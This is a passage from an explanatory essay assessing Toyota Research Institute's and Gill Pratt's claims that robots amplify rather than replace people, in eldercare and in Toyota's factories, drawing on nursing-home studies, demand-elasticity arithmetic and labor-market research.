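These tests used mostly hand-designed software and came before the institute's large behavior models, so they are a poor guide to what its robots can do now. Toyota Research Institute still lists helping an aging society among its robotics goals, but the work hasn't returned to the home. Its research on how people use robots now concentrates on Toyota's factories, which are also short of workers.

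### What older people have at home in 2026

At the MIT conference in 2017, Pratt predicted robots for healthy older people within five years and robots for the infirm in 15. Robots for the infirm would take longer because they touch people, leave less room for error and need approval from regulators. Toyota had already run into this difficulty with a machine for lifting patients in and out of bed, which it demonstrated in 2011. Its engineers had tested the machine only on healthy volunteers, and shelved it when they discovered that frail people needed a gentler touch.

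The first of those deadlines passed in 2022. Toyota unveiled its small Human Support Robot in 2012. In 2018 the robot could lift only about two and a half pounds, and Toyota's *Changing the Future Through Gentle Touch* shows that it is still in research. Pratt also told The Economist, in about 2019, that domestic robots would help people cook within a decade, which leaves roughly three years.

Brenda and Brian Marquis, an older couple in New Hampshire whose second service dog had died, have a robot named Robbie. The Herald-Star's *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) describes how Robbie rolls into their living room several times a day and asks whether they want to exercise. Robbie amplifies the couple modestly, since they still do the exercise. But home robots that are both helpful and lifelike are "still mostly a pipe dream", according to the same story on ABC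 News, although some developers are getting closer. In demonstrations of newer humanoids for the home, people have often operated the robots remotely.

### Robots and staff in Japanese care homes

Care homes have had robots for longer, and they also provide a test of Pratt's views. He said in 2017 that home care was "just not a very good job", hard and badly paid, and that he saw no risk of a surplus of workers.

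The economists Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka, in *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), studied a 2017 survey of about 860 Japanese nursing homes. Homes that buy robots may already be growing or better run, so the economists estimated the robots' effects using differences in local subsidies, which made robots cheaper in some places than in others. Robots led homes to employ more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and made it easier to keep staff. They also lowered the monthly pay of regular nurses, which the economists thought might reflect lighter duties.

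A later study by the same economists, *Robots and Labor in Nursing Homes* (2025), followed homes over time and again found that employment and staff retention rose with robot use. The homes also restrained residents less often and had fewer cases of pressure sores. The link with employment was strongest for monitoring robots, which watch residents and, much like Toyota's loom, alert staff when something is wrong.

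The anthropologist James Wright found that robots added to the work of staff at a Japanese nursing home, who had to move, clean, explain and watch over the machines. For *Robots Won't Save Japan* (2023), Wright spent months at the home while it was trying out a lifting machine; Paro, a robotic seal for comforting people; and Pepper, a talking humanoid. Care workers gave up on the lifting machine within days because wheeling it from room to room took time they could have spent with residents. When Pepper led exercises, a worker had to stand beside it, copying its movements and repeating its instructions. One resident grew so attached to Paro that she would not eat or go to bed without it.

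The two sets of findings can be reconciled. Wright closely observed one home where the robots needed constant attention, while the economists counted staff across hundreds of homes. The improvements in care suggest that robots brought a real benefit. Homes also found it easier to keep workers, which would be unlikely if robots only made the job harder, though the higher staffing could still mean that robots create some work. A sensor that calls for help when a resident gets out of bed can save a worker many trips down the corridor, unlike a robot that needs an escort.

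Lifting robots have spread slowly. The government estimated in about 2019 that 8% of nursing homes had them, though it had aimed for four-fifths of older people receiving care to get some of it from a robot by 2020.

### Human company

A robot that saves work could still leave older people lonelier if families visit less or managers use the time saved to cut staff. Pratt answers that robots can help people connect with each other. In 2020 he said this is why social robots, and telepresence robots that let a distant person see and speak, can have psychological benefits. His "time machine" was also meant to help people relate to each other as they used to.

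There is some evidence that robots can help people connect with each other. Randall and colleagues cite work on ElliQ, a tabletop companion that connects people with family and friends, and on Paro, which has encouraged conversation between people in nursing homes. Some older people also have little company for a robot to displace. Older Japanese men who live alone talk to others much less often than older women who live alone, according to the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Robots for Ageing Societies*, and Japan has too few caregivers to visit them.

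But Pratt's answer covers only what a robot can do, not the objection about what relatives and managers will do once they have one. A robot that is good at arranging video calls could still make a daughter feel that she needn't visit. The American residents who met QT liked it and were happy to play games with it, yet six of the nine thought staff were better for reminders about appointments and medicine. A robot can easily give these reminders, but they may be one of the few regular reasons for a person to stop by and see a care home resident.

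## Jobs: whether amplifying workers keeps them employed

Shortly before joining Toyota, Pratt wrote about robots and employment, and he was more worried than he sounds when he speaks for the company. *Is a Cambrian Explosion Coming for Robotics?* (2015), published in the Journal of Economic Perspectives, compares robotics with the period about half a billion years ago when animal life suddenly diversified. He thought something similar could happen to robots through cloud robotics, which lets them share what they learn over the internet, and deep learning, which lets them apply it to new situations.

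Capable robots could then replace many workers very quickly and leave them with little to offer the new economy, as Hsu explained in *What a Robot 'Cambrian Explosion' Means*. Pratt thought the result might resemble the music business, which pays "superstar wages" to a few talented people and little to everybody else. Recording helps to explain this, because it lets one singer's performance reach every listener.

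### Pratt's remedies in 2015

Pratt still saw "reason to embrace the pending robotics revolution", and he considered three ways for people to live in such an economy.

One argument was that customers would pay extra for human work, as they already do for handmade goods and concert tickets. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, accepts that this would help. As machines make more of a product, buyers value each extra unit less, which leaves them more willing to spend on things only people can provide. But Trammell expects the premium only to slow the fall in workers' share of income, partly because many things that need no human labor will also stay scarce. The premium may also go to only a few people, since fans pay most to see the stars.

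Pratt also imagined that everyone might own a robot worker and enjoy the leisure. He recognized that this would first require a plan for distributing "robot capital". IZA World of Labor's *Who owns the robots rules the world* suggests that workers could hold shares or stock options, or take part of their pay from profits. They would need this stake early, because people who have already lost their jobs can't easily buy one.

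Pratt's most unusual idea was to pay people for their personal preferences. Even if machines surpass human bodies and brains, companies will still want to know what people like. Siegel (2015), in *Gill Pratt*, noted his complaint that people give advertisers this information for free. But advertisers want to know the tastes of people who can buy things, so those who had lost their wages would earn the least from this.

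All of this assumes that robots will replace many workers, whereas Toyota holds that automation amplifies their labor. Both can be true if the essay describes what may happen across the economy and Toyota is describing only what it intends to do. Pratt has not shown how that intention would prevent the outcome he feared. He repeated Toyota's philosophy in *Developing Intelligent Machines for a Human-Centric Future* without mentioning displacement or who would own the robots.

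### One minder and twenty looms

When each worker produces more, the number of jobs can rise or fall, because it equals total output divided by output per worker. If Toyota's self-stopping loom lets one person mind 20 looms instead of one, all the minders keep their jobs only if customers buy 20 times as much cloth.

Suppose that wages stay the same, labor is the only cost, and the owner passes the whole saving on to customers. The price of cloth then falls to a twentieth. How much more cloth people buy depends on the price elasticity of demand, *e*, which is the percentage rise in sales for a one percent fall in price. If *e* is constant, sales grow by a factor of 20 to the power *e*, and dividing by 20 gives the change in jobs:

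jobs after ÷ jobs before = 20^(*e* − 1)

The loom amplifies each minder equally whether *e* is 1.2 or 0.5. When *e* is 1.2, sales rise to about 36 times their old level and jobs rise to about 1.8 times their old number. When *e* is 0.5, sales rise to only about 4.5 times their old level and jobs fall to about 0.22 of their old number.

In practice labor is never the only cost, which makes the outcome worse for the minders. If yarn, machines and power made up half the original cost and got no cheaper, the price would fall only to 52.5% of its old level. Starting from 100 minders, the numbers employed afterwards would be:

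| Elasticity of demand (*e*) | Labor is the whole cost | Labor is half the cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 22 | 7 |
| 1.0 | 100 | 10 |
| 1.2 | 182 | 11 |

In the right-hand column, *e* would have to be about 4.6 for all 100 to keep their jobs. Higher sales would also create work for people who spin yarn or build looms, but a minder may not be able to switch to that work.

Elasticity also changes over time. When cloth gets cheap, families with few clothes buy many more, until their wardrobes are full. Pratt's favorite example comes from a time when Japan was poor, but in his 2015 essay he imagined robots eventually satisfying the demand for goods, in which case amplified workers would lose their jobs.

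The same arithmetic applies to cars. In February 2026, Leussink of Reuters cited a newspaper report that Toyota aimed to make about 11.3 million vehicles in 2028, roughly 10% more than its 2026 plan. Toyota called such figures a rough reference for suppliers. If output grew by 10% and output per worker by 25%, the company would need 12% fewer workers. Jobs can still grow where production is new. For example, Toyota expects to employ about 2,800 people at an Indian plant that will make 100,000 vehicles a year from 2029.

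### Workers as teachers

At Ride AI in 2025, Pratt proposed that factory workers should teach AI systems to do the dull parts of the work. He also wanted factories to make a much wider variety of products instead of so many identical ones. This matters for employment because workers in a factory that keeps changing its products always have something new to teach the machines.

Toyota has begun trying this with ELEY, a wheeled humanoid robot. 李 reports in *丰田计划在制造业务中部署40万台机器人，助力生产自动化* that a worker puts on a tool shaped like ELEY's fingers and repeats a standard operation while the robot watches. Blake (2026) reports in *Toyota Robot Rollout Targets 400,000 Units by 2028* that ELEY folded T-shirts almost perfectly at a September 2026 demonstration, after about 1,500 repetitions over two weeks. Toyota wants to capture the skills of its roughly 18,000 *takumi*, or master craftspeople, and share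 those skills among its plants.

A rough calculation shows how much fleet learning could reduce the number of teachers. Suppose one worker can teach a skill in two weeks, or about 25 a year, and each of Toyota's roughly 60 plants needs 400 new skills a year. The plants would need 960 teachers in total if they had no skills in common, but only 16 if they all needed the same 400 and shared the lessons.

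The real number would depend on how much the plants' work overlaps and how hard it is to teach. Many factory tasks are harder than folding a T-shirt, and a new car model may require more lessons. But teaching would employ many people only if the variety of work grew faster than large behavior models reduce the teaching each skill needs.

Toyota also hopes that trained robots will eventually help teach new employees. This could preserve skills that would otherwise be lost when a master retires. But if robots take over the simpler jobs in which beginners now gain experience, Toyota could later have fewer masters to learn from.

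Pratt's comparison with Wikipedia raises the question of pay, because Wikipedia's contributors are volunteers and he said nothing about money. A factory worker would presumably earn a wage for the hours spent teaching a robot, but the company could use the lesson for years in thousands of robots. The lesson is like the recorded music in his 2015 essay, except that musicians can earn royalties on copies. The essay's objection to giving away personal preferences for free also applies to giving away a skill. Paying the workers who teach robots a royalty or a share of the profits would answer that objection.

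### Toyota's pledge and its humanoid robots

In May 2025 Pratt discussed Toyota's plans for humanoid robots with the trade newspaper Automotive News. Toyota Research Institute's *Toyota joins race for humanoid robot workers* summarized the interview as a pledge to "amplify — not replace — people". The summary gave no number of jobs or date for the pledge, so it is hard for anyone outside Toyota to check.

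The pledge also covers only Toyota, and other employers could replace workers using methods the institute helped to develop. The institute's partner Boston Dynamics is mostly owned by Hyundai, a rival carmaker that plans to put "tens of thousands" of robots in its own facilities, according to Semafor.

Toyota's Canadian subsidiary provides the first test with humanoids that a company pays to use. After a yearlong trial, it leased seven Digit robots from the Oregon company Agility Robotics to move bins of parts to and from conveyor belts and robotic carts. According to Assembly Magazine, the robots are at the Woodstock, Ontario, plant that builds the RAV4. Two people familiar with the lease told Semafor that manufacturers have trouble filling this kind of job. In Agility Robotics' announcement (2026), the subsidiary's president, Tim Hollander, said Digit would "improve the team member experience"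 and make the plants more efficient.

Semafor reported no layoffs connected with the robots. Seven machines are too few to change total employment much at Toyota's second-largest manufacturing operation outside Japan, so they provide little evidence about the effect of hundreds.

Agility's sales pitch is more informative. According to Semafor, its chief executive said the robots would pay for themselves in less than two years compared with a person earning $30 an hour. At 2,000 hours a year, that person earns $120,000 in two years. The comparison counts a worker's wages as the saving, so in the customer's accounts Digit replaces a worker, even if the job was vacant. The Robot Report instead gave $30 an hour as the full price of the robot. If both figures were right, a robot working one person's hours at the same speed would save nothing, so one of the two outlets probably misread the number.

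News of a far larger plan came out in September 2026. From 2028 Toyota intends to install 150,000 robots in its own plants and 250,000 in those of its group companies, while spending about $6.4 billion a year on renovating and rebuilding factories. Its executive vice president, Hiroki Nakajima, said the robots were meant to coexist with people, not replace them. Ciupek (2026) gave *400.000 neue Roboter* a less reassuring headline, which translates as "Toyota is building its own workforce".

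The total overstates how much new automation is coming because it includes replacements for existing equipment, as The Village Україна's *Toyota планує залучити 400 тисяч роботів для роботи на своїх заводах* (2026) pointed out. Blake expects most of the machines to be conventional industrial robots, but Toyota has not disclosed how many will be humanoids or how it will divide the work between robots and people. Nakajima's promise could be tested if Toyota published the number of workers, their hours and their pay at each plant before and after the robots arrive.

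### Employment where AI automates or augments

Earlier industrial robots give some reason for concern. Economists estimate that in the United States, each additional robot per thousand workers lowered the share of people in work by 0.18 to 0.34 percentage points and wages by 0.25 to 0.5%. These estimates cover whole local labor markets, so they can include job losses that a company's pledge to keep its own workers would not prevent. A carmaker that adopts robots may win customers from its rivals and keep all its workers, while the rivals lay theirs off.

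More recent research on AI separates uses that take over a task from uses that help a person do it. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used US payroll records to show that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed occupations since late 2022. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate tasks, with no similar decline where they mostly used it to augment their own work.

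This supports Pratt's belief that the distinction matters for jobs. But the evidence comes from work such as programming and customer service, and from AI that produces text and code, so it may not apply to factories. The occupations may also differ in other ways that affect hiring. AI that augments one worker can still reduce the number of workers an employer needs, as the loom does.

Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, distinguish between automating the expert parts of a job and automating the inexpert parts, a distinction that fits factory work better. They studied four decades of changes in US occupations. When automation removed the inexpert parts, wages rose but employment fell, because the remaining work required more skill and fewer people could do it. When it removed the expert parts, wages fell but employment rose, because more people qualified.

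Toyota is attempting both kinds of automation. Digit's bin-moving takes little expertise, so handing it to robots should leave better-paid jobs for fewer people. ELEY is supposed to learn what master craftspeople know. If it succeeds, less experienced workers could do more of the remaining work, but the masters' skill would earn less. Pratt's amplification is meant to keep workers in their jobs and make those jobs more valuable. Autor and Thompson found that automation tended to improve either employment or wages and worsen the other.

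### Robots in posts that nobody takes

The best defense of Pratt's view is that many of these robots fill jobs for which companies can't find workers. He said at Ride AI that there was a "tremendous shortage of factory workers" in the United States and throughout the world. TechCrunch's *In Japan, the robot isn't coming for your job* describes Japanese companies turning to robots to stay productive as the workforce shrinks. Toyota's Japanese plants already use 436 Geekplus mobile robots to move materials. Robotics and Automation News' *Geekplus installs more than 400 autonomous mobile robots at multiple Toyota plants* gives labor shortages and new rules on truck drivers' work as the reasons. Filling a vacant job with a robot can also protect other workers' jobs if the production line would otherwise slow down.

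Robots can let more people do factory work, too. In Toyota Times' *A Workplace for All*, Toyota logistics engineer Yono explained that limits on lifting keep women out of many jobs that involve carrying parts. If robots do the carrying, Toyota can move people into roles where everyone can contribute equally. Pratt rarely emphasizes this kind of amplification, in which the machine increases the number of people who can do the job. The Japanese nursing homes that kept more staff after adopting robots are some evidence that automation and hiring can rise together when workers are scarce.

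But whether a job is hard to fill depends partly on what it pays. Some people who refuse to move bins for $30 an hour might do it for $40, or for shorter shifts. Without robots, a labor shortage pushes employers to offer such terms. Once a robot can do the work for the equivalent of $30 an hour, the employer has little reason to pay more, so even a robot that replaces no one can hold down wages.

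Labor shortages also end, and they differ from place to place. A robot that a plant bought to fill a vacancy will still be there in a recession, when people want the job. And Toyota plans to share what its robots learn among plants around the world, so a skill that a robot learns in Japan because no workers are available could later let robots replace workers in a country with plenty of applicants.
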